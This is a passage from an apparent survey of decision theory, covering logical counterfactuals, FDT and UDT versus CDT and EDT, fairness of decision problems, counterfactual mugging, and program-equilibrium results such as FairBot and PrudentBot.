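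A defender of the claim about fair problems can exclude the probabilistic version of Troll Bridge as unfair, since two agents who both cross may get different payoffs depending on why they crossed. That objection doesn't apply to the purely logical version. The two versions create a dilemma for the proof-based approach, because an agent without some form of the chicken rule is open to spurious proofs, but every version of Troll Bridge in the post exploits some form of that rule.

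### Graphs and proofs

Soares and Fallenstein described two attempts to formalise UDT's counterfactuals and found neither satisfactory. The graphical attempt uses the same kind of intervention as FDT, but on a whole policy.

This requires knowing what depends on the agent's algorithm. Suppose an opponent in a prisoner's dilemma copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The graph should make the opponent's move depend on both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. Finding exact copies of the algorithm isn't enough to establish that dependence. Another opponent might rely on a rough model of the agent that doesn't include the algorithm.

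The proof-based version is the same algorithm as modal UDT, so it doesn't need a graph. But it can recommend bad policies for other programs. Suppose the policies High, Medium and Low pay 3, 2 and 1, and we use the algorithm to find the best policy for a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program doesn't return Medium, so it also proves that if the program returns Medium, the payoff is 3. Depending on the order in which it checks the policies, the algorithm may recommend Medium.

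Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed in 2014 that this doesn't happen when the algorithm evaluates its own choice, for the same reason that modal UDT needs no separate chicken rule. So the method succeeds because of a special feature of self-reference, and its success is little reason to think logical implication is the right way to understand counterfactuals in general. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent, and what it would mean for the rock to have chosen High.

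FDT has the same gap. Yudkowsky and Soares first consider an operator called true, which would update an agent's beliefs P to represent a scenario where a given logical sentence is true. With V for the agent's utility and x for her observations, FDT would choose

the action a that maximises E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a))

They say it isn't clear how to define this operator, so they give the agent a graph G as well and use

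the action a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

This approach no longer needs the missing definition, but it needs a method for constructing the graph, which is also missing. They call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

### Conditional probabilities over logical statements

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention another option, conditioning on the logical statement that the decision function returns *a*. An agent can know a program's source code without knowing its output, just as a mathematician can understand a conjecture without knowing whether it is true. While the agent is unsure, each possible output has a positive probability, so the conditional expectations exist. But they say that nobody has a formal definition of these probabilities that works for false logical sentences.

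Leaving some uncertainty about the agent's choice doesn't ensure that the conditional expectations are sensible. In the cosmic ray problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. Suppose an EDT agent believes that she almost always takes the $1. She reasons that if she takes the $100, a cosmic ray has almost certainly hit her and she will lose $900 overall. So she takes the $1, which confirms her belief. Both expectations are well defined and accurate, but almost every time she gets $99 less than she could have.

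We could force the agent to try each action occasionally at random, so that she learns what it leads to. This works only if she cannot predict when she will experiment. Even then, the results may mislead her, because an unpredictable act can have different consequences from the same act chosen as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read her source code. The interviewer might not foresee a random theft, or might overlook it as a one-off, but would not hire someone who steals as a policy. The applicant's experiments would therefore make stealing look better than it is.

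*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* gives a more general limit. It uses a problem similar to drnickbone's ten boxes, where the predictor relies on the agent's own beliefs about what she will choose. With n boxes, an agent who is never certain of her choice assigns a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to choosing a box with a lower conditional expectation. AIXI avoids this result because its environments, unlike a predictor, can't respond to its uncertainty about its own choice.

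### Keeping counterfactuals and conditionals separate

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argues that an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from her conditional expectations will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. He therefore proposes a compromise in which the two agree but neither is calculated from the other, because calculating them that way causes problems on Troll Bridge.

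Suppose an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations for crossing the bridge are both 10. The argument against crossing starts by assuming that her logic proves that crossing leads to −10. Under that assumption, her conditional expectation falls to −10, but her counterfactual expectation may remain at 10. If it does, she would still cross, for a good reason, and the bridge would hold. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore no longer make crossing bad, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Without the theorem, nothing requires her actual conditional expectation to fall, so both expectations can be 10.

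The difficulty is finding rules that make them agree in other problems too. Demski considers a repeated Newcomb's problem in which the first box holds $1 and the second may hold $10. If p is the probability that the agent takes only the second box, an agent who reasons causally expects 10p from doing so and 1 + 10p from taking both. If she takes only the second box as an experiment and receives $10, she believes she would have received $11 by taking both. She can believe this forever, because no observation can show what would have happened on that round if she had taken both.

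Demski wants extra constraints that would let the agent learn the correlation without failing on Troll Bridge. He says he has not yet constructed them, and that none of the proposals he considers would handle counterfactual mugging, which requires an updateless choice.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the related question of when agents keep their properties over time. Earlier work on this question dealt with agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion, and Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle there too. The paper instead sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT. An agent that keeps its decision rule still has to evaluate actions it won't take, so these results would complement an account of logical counterfactuals rather than replace one.

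### What an outside observer can compare

Despite these difficulties, an outsider can still score finished programs. In the five-and-ten problem, she can run "return 5", "return 10" and the proof-searching agent in turn and record payoffs of 5, 10 and 5. These are the amounts the programs actually earn, so she doesn't need to know what any of them would have earned with a different output.

The agent can't use this method as easily as we can. When we write a decision problem with a slot for an agent, we have already divided the world into the agent and everything else, and Demski and Garrabrant describe making this division as most of the work. An agent inside the world has to find the division herself.

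Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of FDT that tries to imitate the observer. The agent asks what would happen if she used a different function f, rather than what would happen if her decision function d had a different output. In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor has predicted d. To make the prediction match her choice, the agent has to imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved like f, so she is again asking what would happen if d had a different output.

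The observer's method also requires the theory to determine a program. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, FDT earns $1,000,000 if its graph connects the prediction to the decision function, but takes both boxes and earns $1,000 if the graph leaves out that connection. Until someone specifies how to draw the graphs, FDT has no defined payoff on a problem stated as a program, so the claim that it does at least as well as every rival is neither true nor false.

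We could choose the best graph for each problem ourselves, but then we would be crediting the theory with our own work. The theory would be like Gloria, the imaginary agent who already knows how decisions map to payoffs. Modal UDT, by contrast, determines a program for every problem in its class, which let Fallenstein and LaVictoire prove where it succeeds and fails.

### Whether any counterfactuals are correct

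A sceptic may say that nobody has found the correct logical counterfactuals because there aren't any. Soares and Fallenstein allow for this, saying it isn't clear that questions about how a contradiction would affect other algorithms are meaningful. Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident and call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

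That comparison is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent may know her own output. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that elliptic curves would have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false, which is closer to the agent's situation because the theorem has been proved. A known proof connects the theorem to elliptic curves, but that doesn't imply that there is one correct answer about what else would change if the theorem were false.

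Demski and Garrabrant consider whether agents invent their counterfactuals, but think this leaves something to explain. People easily choose $10 over $5. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might say that she would have to be blind to take the $5. That prediction is absurd but harmless, because the $5 still looks worse. The formal agents make equally absurd predictions about the better option, so they reject it.

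If there are no correct logical counterfactuals, "FDT" would refer to a family of theories, one for each way of constructing hypotheticals. We could still compare the payoffs of fully specified members, but a defender of FDT could no longer argue that one member is right because it uses the true counterfactuals.

Defenders of FDT also reply that CDT has the same problem. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature fix the agent's physical act, so do(Act = a) also describes something impossible whenever a isn't the act she takes. If a CDT agent who took both boxes considers what would have happened had she taken one, she imagines that a perfect predictor made a mistake. Soares and Fallenstein add that CDT needs a single node for the agent's act, though the act results from many transistors or neurons. If some choices require so much computation that the machine overheats, a model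 with one node for the choice may leave out that effect.

The program for Newcomb's problem shows the limit of this reply. Suppose A() takes both boxes, so the environment returns $1,000. To evaluate one-boxing, CDT changes only the result of the second call to A(), which gives the choice, and the edited environment returns $0. FDT also changes the result of the first call, which gives the prediction, and the edited environment returns $1,000,000. Both edits produce valid programs that describe something A() doesn't do, but the theories disagree about which calls to change.

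Determinism is a problem for both theories, but CDT has the easier task. It only has to find the place where the agent acts, while FDT has to find every place where the same computation matters, including places where the code is disguised. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that CDT can also rely on Judea Pearl's account of how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, while FDT has no equivalent.

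In Newcomb's problem, FDT's edit gives the same result as replacing the player with a one-boxing program. In drnickbone's first diagonal problem the results differ, because FDT's edit also changes the simulated agent, while an observer who replaces the player leaves the simulation unchanged. Pointwise optimality uses the observer's comparison.

### Why dominance can't decide

Dominance can't settle which counterfactuals to use, because each theory has its own version of it, depending on what the theory holds constant. The results for Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and for the smoking lesion problem are:

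| Theory | What it holds constant | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | everything the act doesn't cause | two-boxing dominates | smoking dominates |
| FDT | how other things depend on the decision function | one-boxing dominates | smoking dominates |
| EDT | the correlations between act and outcome | one-boxing dominates | refraining dominates |

The EDT row uses a looser definition from Yudkowsky and Soares, in which one act "dominates" another if it has the higher conditional expectation. In the smoking lesion problem, the conditional expectations are $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. Few people would accept this as an independent argument for refraining, since it only repeats EDT's recommendation.

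Yudkowsky and Soares say the same about the causal argument for two-boxing. They compare it to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. A causal decision theorist can reply that the contents of the boxes are already fixed when she chooses.

FDT's version also gives a less clear verdict when the predictor is fallible. Suppose we hold constant whether the predictor makes a mistake. If she is right, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. If she is wrong, one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,001,000. With a 99% predictor, one-boxing is far better on average but worse in the 1% of cases where she is wrong, so neither option dominates. The argument for one-boxing then rests on expected utility, and calculating that again raises the question of which hypotheticals to use.

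## What counts as the same policy

A problem is extensional if any two agents that act alike get the same outcome, so whether a problem is extensional depends on what counts as acting alike. Two programs may both go left, yet differ in how likely they were to go left, in what they would have done if they had seen something else, or in how long they took to decide. Anyone defining fair problems has to choose which of these differences are allowed to affect the outcome.

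### From actions to source code

In the following environment program, the agent always sees a green light and never a red one:

```
E(A):
    choice = A("green")
    if A("red") is "left":  return 10
    otherwise:              return 0
```

Suppose one program always goes left, while another goes left on green and right on red. Both see green and go left, but the first gets 10 and the second gets 0. This environment is unfair if behaviour means the action taken, since both went left, but fair if behaviour means the policy, since their policies differ.

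There are at least five things we could require two agents to share before we count them as behaving alike:

- the action they take
- the probabilities with which they take each action, given what they observed
- their policy, which gives those probabilities for every observation they might make in the problem
- the function they compute, which gives an output for every possible input, including inputs from other problems
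- their source code

Agents who match on one item also match on every item above it, apart from luck in how a coin lands. If we set the standard further down the list, an environment has to treat fewer agents alike, so more problems count as fair.

| What the environment pays for | Action | Probabilities | Policy | Function | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking one box | fair | fair | fair | fair | fair |
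| Being certain to take one box | unfair | fair | fair | fair | fair |
| Going left on a red light that never appears | unfair | unfair | fair | fair | fair |
| Taking two boxes in some other problem | unfair | unfair | unfair | fair | fair |
| Deciding in under a million steps | unfair | unfair | unfair | unfair | fair |

The second row resembles Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor leaves box B empty for people who toss a coin. That version is unfair if only the choice counts as behaviour, but fair if the probabilities count. In the last column, even a prize for running a standard implementation of CDT is fair, so a definition of fairness based on source code excludes no problems.

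A fairness standard based on actions excludes too much for FDT's defenders. Two agents might face the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor. One would take only box B whatever she saw, and the other would take both boxes if B were full but only B if it were empty. Both end up taking only box B, but the first gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing. The problem is therefore unfair by this standard, so the standard excludes one of the few cases in which FDT earns more than both EDT and CDT.

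Whether a problem is fair also depends on how we list the actions. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a machine may overheat if a choice takes too much computation. An environment that responds to the heat is unfair if "left" is one action however long it takes, but fair, as a chess clock is, if "left after one second" and "left after ten seconds" are different actions. The logical definition of extensionality doesn't determine which list is right, because its formulas a₁, …, aₘ stand for whatever actions or policies we chose to list.

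### Two copies that must choose differently

In 2010 Wei Dai described a problem that exposed a fault in his own theory. Someone copies an agent and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy sees its number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise, neither gets anything. With S for the agent's program, the environment returns the copies' total winnings:

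```
E(S):
    if S(1) and S(2) differ:  return 20
    otherwise:                return 0
```

There are four policies:

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

The problem is fair if behaviour means the policy. Knowing that copy 1 chose A isn't enough to tell us what it earned.

Suppose each copy considers only its own action. If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will choose as it does, both options lead to $0. If it assumes that copy 2 will choose the opposite, both lead to $20. If it treats copy 2's choice as an independent coin toss, both are worth $10 on average. The options tie under each assumption, and copy 2 faces the same tie. If the program breaks ties by choosing A, both copies choose A and get nothing.

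Dai's original UDT worked this way, choosing the best output for the input it had received. In a later explanation quoted alongside *UDT1.01*, a post on the theory's history and computational cost, he said he had assumed that optimising each action would somehow optimise the whole policy. His revised theory, UDT1.1, which is the version McAllister wrote down, searches through the policies before it looks at its input. Both copies therefore find the same two winning policies and settle on the same one, perhaps whichever comes first in a list. If that policy is "A on 1, B on 2", each copy looks up its own number and they collect the $20.

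One participant in the discussion argued that the original theory could succeed too. That theory uses an unspecified "mathematical intuition" to estimate each output's consequences. Suppose that under this intuition, copy 1 estimates that A leads to $20 and B to nothing, while copy 2 estimates the reverse. Copy 1 then chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. Another participant called this cheating, because whoever supplied the intuition had already chosen the strategies. The example shows that the original theory permits a successful agent, but not that the theory provides a way to find one, just as a well-chosen graph doesn't show that FDT provides a way to find its graphs.

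Copies that choose their actions separately can also do poorly when only one joint policy is best. Suppose they get $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. If each copy expects the other to press button 1 and treats that choice as fixed, it presses button 1 too. Both pressing button 1 is a Nash equilibrium, because neither copy could do better by changing only its own choice. *UDT1.01* points out that a Nash equilibrium can be worse than the best joint policy even when all the players want the same thing.

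### When the difference matters

Yudkowsky and Soares's published version of FDT chooses single actions. They think that choosing policies instead matters only in some dilemmas with several agents, and they say it makes no difference to the problems in their paper.

Their calculation for the transparent boxes helps explain why. The formula has a separate variable for FDT's output on each observation, so an agent who considers what to do on seeing a full box also needs a guess about what she would do on seeing an empty one. Let q be her probability of taking both boxes if box B is empty. With a 99% predictor, the expected payoffs are

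- taking only a full box B: $990,000 + $10 × q
- taking both boxes when B is full: $10,010 + $990 × q

Taking only box B when it is full is a far better policy for every q from 0 to 1, so she doesn't need to get q right. In Dai's problem, by contrast, the agent's guess about her other output determines which action looks better.

But Dai's problem also works with one agent. Suppose a predictor shows a single agent either 1 or 2, chosen at random, and pays her $20 if her answer differs from the one she would have given to the other number. The four policies earn the same amounts as before. Counting the predictor as a second agent wouldn't explain the difficulty, because Newcomb's problem would then have two agents as well, and choosing single actions causes no trouble there. *UDT1.01* gives a more general version, in which a predictor considers what an agent would do in four situations with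 two actions each, and can attach any payoff to each of the 16 combinations. Choosing actions separately is risky whenever the best action in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another, however many agents there are.

A similar question arises across problems. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks whether supposing that FDT gives a different answer in one problem also changes its answers in others. If those answers may change too, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another. Choosing a whole policy settles this for the observations within one problem, but it doesn't determine which outputs to hold fixed in other problems.

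### Before or after the coin lands

In counterfactual mugging, which came up earlier with heads and tails swapped, a perfect predictor asks the agent for $100 if a fair coin lands tails. If it lands heads, she gives $10,000 to an agent who would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the two policies are worth

- paying on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- refusing on tails: $0

Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing.

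If the coin lands heads, nobody asks the agent to do anything, so an agent who would have paid and an agent who would have refused both do nothing. Only the first gets $10,000. As with the red light, the problem is fair only if an agent's behaviour includes what it would have done in a situation that never arose.

Even if we accept that, we still have to decide how to score the policies. Payers do $4,950 better than refusers when we average over both sides of the coin, but $100 worse when we count only agents who have seen tails. Requiring accurate beliefs for a problem to be fair doesn't tell us which score to use, because the agent's beliefs are accurate both before the toss, when she gives tails a probability of one half, and afterwards, when she knows that it came up.

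Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent should choose policies because this gives her more options. She can always pick the policy of responding to each observation as an updating agent would, while an updating agent can't always follow the best policy. This shows that she does at least as well as an updating agent when we score both with the probabilities she had in advance, but not that those are the right probabilities to use after tails.

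In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz distinguishes two ways a plan can be rational. A plan is rationally choosable if someone comparing complete plans could rationally pick it, and rationally implementable if she could rationally carry out each step when she reached it. The principle of dynamic consistency requires the two to coincide. For a CDT agent in counterfactual mugging, the plan to pay is rationally choosable but not rationally implementable. She would choose to pay if she could bind herself before the predictor examined her, but she would refuse after the coin landed tails.

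Defenders of UDT deny that she should reconsider. According to *UDT1.01*, an observation tells an agent where she is among the possible courses of events but doesn't remove the others from consideration. Some go further and treat all possible worlds as equally actual, differing only in the weight the agent gave them at the start. Someone who cares only about what happens in the actual world can reply that the $10,000 was never there to be won. The two sides disagree about which outcomes count, and knowing the payoffs in each branch doesn't resolve that.

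### If the prior is wrong

The probabilities an agent starts with are her prior. If h is the probability of heads, paying is worth

$10,000 × h − $100 × (1 − h)

which is positive whenever h is above 1/101. Paying is therefore the better policy even for quite a biased coin. But if the coin lands heads only once in 200 tosses, payers lose $49.50 on average. An agent who believed it was fair would have expected to gain $4,950.

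An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, because a policy may prescribe different actions after different histories. Suppose the game repeats, and the agent thinks the coin is either fair or has tails on both sides. Let r be her prior probability that it is fair. In each round, the predictor considers only what the agent would do if that round's toss landed tails. After k tails in a row, the best policy is to pay if

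99 × r > (1 − r) × 2ᵏ

With r = 1/2, she pays on the first six tails and refuses from the seventh, so a coin with two tails costs her $600. If she was 99.9999% sure that the coin was fair, she pays 26 times and loses $2,600. If she was certain, she pays forever. The policy lets her learn, but her prior determines whether she does and how much she loses first.

A real agent's prior would have to cover much more than a coin, including who can predict the agent, how well, and what they do in response. *UDT1.01* objects that UDT1.1 puts all this into the problem description, which takes a huge amount of data, without explaining where the data comes from. With two possible observations and two actions at each of ten steps, there are 1,023 histories after which the agent must act, and 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷. In the most general kind of environment, what happens next can depend on the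 whole policy.

For any policy, there is also an environment that rewards that policy and punishes every other. Like the buddy environments described earlier, these environments are fair by the standard of policies, but nobody could learn to do well in all of them. The post therefore recommends considering only environments with enough structure for an agent to learn how others respond to her. Unlike a fairness condition, this restriction excludes problems that treat everyone alike but that nobody could learn in time.

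The choice of prior becomes harder if the predictor replaces the coin with a distant digit of π, and asks for money if the digit is odd. An agent who hasn't calculated the digit may give odd and even a probability of one half each, and find paying worthwhile for the usual reason, but an agent who can calculate it at once may never have been uncertain. There was no earlier moment when the digit could have turned out differently, so we can't simply score policies from "before the toss", and have to decide how much mathematics the agent may know when she chooses her policy. And if the digit is in fact even, the predictor has to work out whether the agent would have paid had it been odd, which requires a logical counterfactual.

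### MacAskill's calculators

So far we have assumed that we know which program or function an agent is running. In his 2019 critique of FDT, William MacAskill argued that there is often no fact about this. An ordinary calculator and a foreign one might work identically, except that the foreign one displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator displays 7336 and the foreign one displays −7336.

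If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, so it computes a different function. If the minus sign marks positive numbers in the foreign country, both calculators add, and only the notation differs. The physical devices are the same under both interpretations. MacAskill concludes that no deeper fact settles whether the two calculators run the same algorithm. Whether a predictor who simulates an agent runs the agent's algorithm would then also depend on interpretation. FDT recommends taking one box if the predictor does run it and both boxes if not.

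Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they are agnostic about what computations ultimately are. To simplify the explanation, they speak of a function that both systems implement, but they suggest that one could instead say that the agents depend on each other. This suggests a reply to MacAskill. Whatever the minus sign means, someone who sees 7336 on our calculator can infer that the foreign one will display −7336. Similarly, suppose a predictor simulates the agent, writes "two" when the simulation takes one box, and fills box B when she has written "two". Her notation is reversed, but box B is still full for one-boxers. An FDT agent needs to know how the contents of box B vary with its output, and changing the notation doesn't affect that.

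The reply deals with the sign convention but not with a harder part of the objection, which is that almost anything can represent an agent's choice if we interpret it freely enough. In the smoking lesion problem, we could read the presence of the lesion as "smoke" and its absence as "refrain". The lesion would then match most people's choices, as a good predictor does. Yudkowsky and Soares want to distinguish the two because the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion doesn't. One way to do so is to ask what would happen if the agent faced different payoffs. The predictor's forecast would change along with the agent's choice, but the lesion would not. This test uses ordinary facts about how physical systems respond to changes, provided that we keep the same interpretation throughout.

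It still doesn't specify how close the match has to be. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai counts two subroutines as logically equivalent if they always give the same output for the same input. By that standard, a predictor's model that agrees with the agent in Newcomb's problem but errs elsewhere isn't equivalent to her. A commenter on UDT asked when two computations that agree on the present input but not on all others should share a variable. One answer was that the problem description, whether in English or in code, has to settle this. That is reasonable for a thought experiment, but it gives little help to an agent who has to write the description herself.

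In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests that an agent could suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in this problem, instead of supposing that a function has a different output. Her supposition could be true, whereas a mathematical function couldn't have a different output. This change also alters some of FDT's advice. In Schwarz's example of the man whose father followed FDT, supposing that the man is disposed to remain childless doesn't change what his father did, so he no longer has a reason to have a child. But an agent facing her twin in a prisoner's dilemma may lose her reason to cooperate, because supposing something about her own disposition needn't change her twin's.

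Extensional fairness needs much less than FDT does. When agents are programs, the environment calls each one and reads its output, so we only need to know whether two outputs are the same string. When people choose boxes, we need to agree on what counts as taking a box, which the rules of the problem can specify. If behaviour means the policy, we also need to know what each person would do after other observations, but we can ask about these dispositions without deciding which algorithm her brain runs.

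The same is true when the environment contains a predictor. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is extensional if box B is full for everyone who takes one box and empty for everyone who takes both. The predictor could use a simulation, a proof or a method nobody understands. An outside observer can therefore classify the problem as fair and compare what different agents earn on it without answering MacAskill's objection. A fact about which function a system computes would matter to fairness only if we matched agents more strictly, by their functions or their code.

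FDT has to answer a different question, which is what in the environment would change if its own output changed. If MacAskill is right that the answer depends on an arbitrary interpretation, the problem is still fair, but FDT makes no definite recommendation and so has no definite payoff to compare with other theories' payoffs. Modal UDT avoids this difficulty when the environment is already a formula, because proofs about the formula determine what follows from each action. But to apply it to a physical predictor, someone has to write the formula, and in doing so decide how the prediction depends on the choice.

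## Whether another agent can be a fair environment

Newcomb's predictor has no stake in the outcome. An opponent with her own payoffs may have good reason to treat two people differently even though they act alike towards her, because she also cares how they treat others. If all such opponents count as unfair, a theorem about fair problems would have little bearing on games, but if they all count as fair, the fair problems include opponents who cooperate only with blue-eyed people.

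The prisoner's dilemma between computer programs makes the difficulty precise. Each player cooperates or defects. Both get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other player with 0. Each player is a program that receives the other's source code before it chooses. Once we fix the opponent Y, the rest is an environment program with a slot for the player:

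```
E(A):
    mine   = A(source code of Y)
    theirs = Y(source code of A)
    return the payoff for (mine, theirs)
```

E reads A's code only by passing it to Y, so whether E is fair depends on what Y does with it.

### FairBot, PrudentBot and their opponents

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, analysed programs of this kind with provability logic. Their main examples are:

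- CooperateBot, which always cooperates
- DefectBot, which always defects
- CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the opponent's source code is identical to its own
- FairBot, which cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot
- PrudentBot, which cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot

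Economists had described programs like CliqueBot since the 1980s. No defector can exploit CliqueBot, but it also defects against a copy of itself that has one extra comment in the code. FairBot avoids this problem, but it isn't obvious what two FairBots will do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation.

Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

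1. From the text of the two programs, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. So PA proves that if A and B are both provable, they are both true.
3. PA also proves that if the single sentence "A and B" is provable, then so is each half.
4. Therefore PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate. The argument doesn't require the two programs to share any text, so they can be written in different programming languages and even search for proofs in different formal systems, provided that both systems include one strong enough for these steps. The outcome does depend on what the programs search for, since two programs that defect only if they find a proof that the other defects would, by the same argument, defect against each other.

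If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so no program can get more than 2 against it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) restates Slepnev's result as an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by replacing its FairBot with another program.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, so it gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault and compare CooperateBot to a cold virus. Someone with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost never does. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus almost always cooperates, but nobody thinks she should cooperate in return by spreading it.

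PrudentBot's second test lets it defect against CooperateBot. The test needs the stronger system PA+1 because FairBot and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot only because they find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 can prove that no such proof exists, but PA can't, since that would establish PA's own consistency. The table gives the row player's payoff.

| | vs CooperateBot | vs DefectBot | vs FairBot | vs PrudentBot |
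|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three against each of these opponents. But as an opponent, it fails the 2017 definition of fairness, which allows an agent's payoff to depend only on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand. CooperateBot and FairBot both cooperate with PrudentBot, but CooperateBot gets 0 and FairBot gets 2 because they would treat DefectBot differently.

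The objection that PrudentBot is unfair would also apply to many other sensible programs. Barasz and colleagues define a modal agent as a program whose action depends only on what is provable about its opponent's actions, towards the program itself and towards simpler modal agents. They prove that if a modal agent's action depends only on what is provable about its opponent's action towards itself, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. PA proves that FairBot and CooperateBot each cooperate with such an agent, so the agent cannot distinguish them. Any modal agent that provably cooperates with FairBot and exploits CooperateBot must therefore take into account how its opponent acts towards another agent.

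Even FairBot isn't extensional. Like a predictor that relies on proofs, it can respond differently to programs that act the same way. It defects against a program that cooperates exactly when PA is consistent, so that program gets 0, while CooperateBot gets 2. Fallenstein's optimality theorem therefore doesn't cover games against FairBot.

FairBot does meet a weaker condition. If PA proves that two players act alike against every opponent, FairBot treats them alike. Barasz and colleagues call programs with this property "behavioral". They show that all modal agents are behavioral and that CliqueBot is not.

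### Why PrudentBot isn't optimal

For any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. That opponent is plainly unfair, and considering only modal agents excludes it. Barasz and colleagues found three other obstacles that this restriction does not remove.

If two modal agents act differently against at least one modal agent, then some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second, and another does the reverse. A player gets at least 2 from an opponent who cooperates and at most 1 from one who defects, so each of the two earns more than the other against some opponent. No modal agent can therefore be pointwise optimal if even one other modal agent behaves differently. Nor does any modal agent dominate another that behaves differently, so Pareto optimality is hardly more useful here than in Leike and Hutter's theorem.

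Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates with a player only if PA proves that the player cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets 1 because it defects against DefectBot.

JustBot cooperates with a player exactly when PA proves that the player cooperates with FairBot, so it always acts as FairBot does. No modal agent can exploit it. But a program that checks for FairBot's exact code, cooperates with that code and defects against everything else will get 3 from JustBot. The best possible result against JustBot is therefore 2 if we count only modal agents as rivals, and 3 if we also count programs that check for exact code.

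The last obstacle is a family of slow cooperators called WaitFairBot, one for each number K. In effect, each cooperates if PA+K proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Its definition also includes the condition that PA+K is consistent, which is true but which weaker systems can't prove. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. PrudentBot then gets 1, while CooperateBot gets 2 for every K. (Barasz and colleagues only sketch the proof, because the full one had grown too long for their paper.)

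WaitFairBot is harder to dismiss as unfair than TrollBot. TrollBot responds to how a player treats DefectBot, while WaitFairBot checks only whether the player cooperates in the game they are playing. PrudentBot does worse than CooperateBot against WaitFairBot because it can't prove that WaitFairBot will cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot may be good enough against the modal agents one would expect to meet, since TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally. They don't know how to make this formal, and the first open problem they list is to find a natural definition of optimality among modal agents. Wei Dai's proposal to judge theories by the problems they will actually face would favour PrudentBot for similar reasons, but it also lacks a formal version.

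### Programs with limited time

FairBot as defined above searches through infinitely many proofs, so no computer can run it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a version, FairBotₖ, that considers only proofs of up to about k characters. If k is too small, two copies find no proof and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens when k is huge, and all of them either guessed that the programs would still defect or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Those who guessed defection expected each search to wait for the other until both ran out of proofs to check.

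In fact the two programs cooperate for every sufficiently large k. The proof needs a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs. Write □ₙ for "provable in at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. If PA, or a similar system, proves

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k

and f(k) grows fast enough, then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. With an efficient way of encoding proofs, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k. For FairBotₖ, p(k) is the statement that it cooperates with itself, and f(k) can be k.

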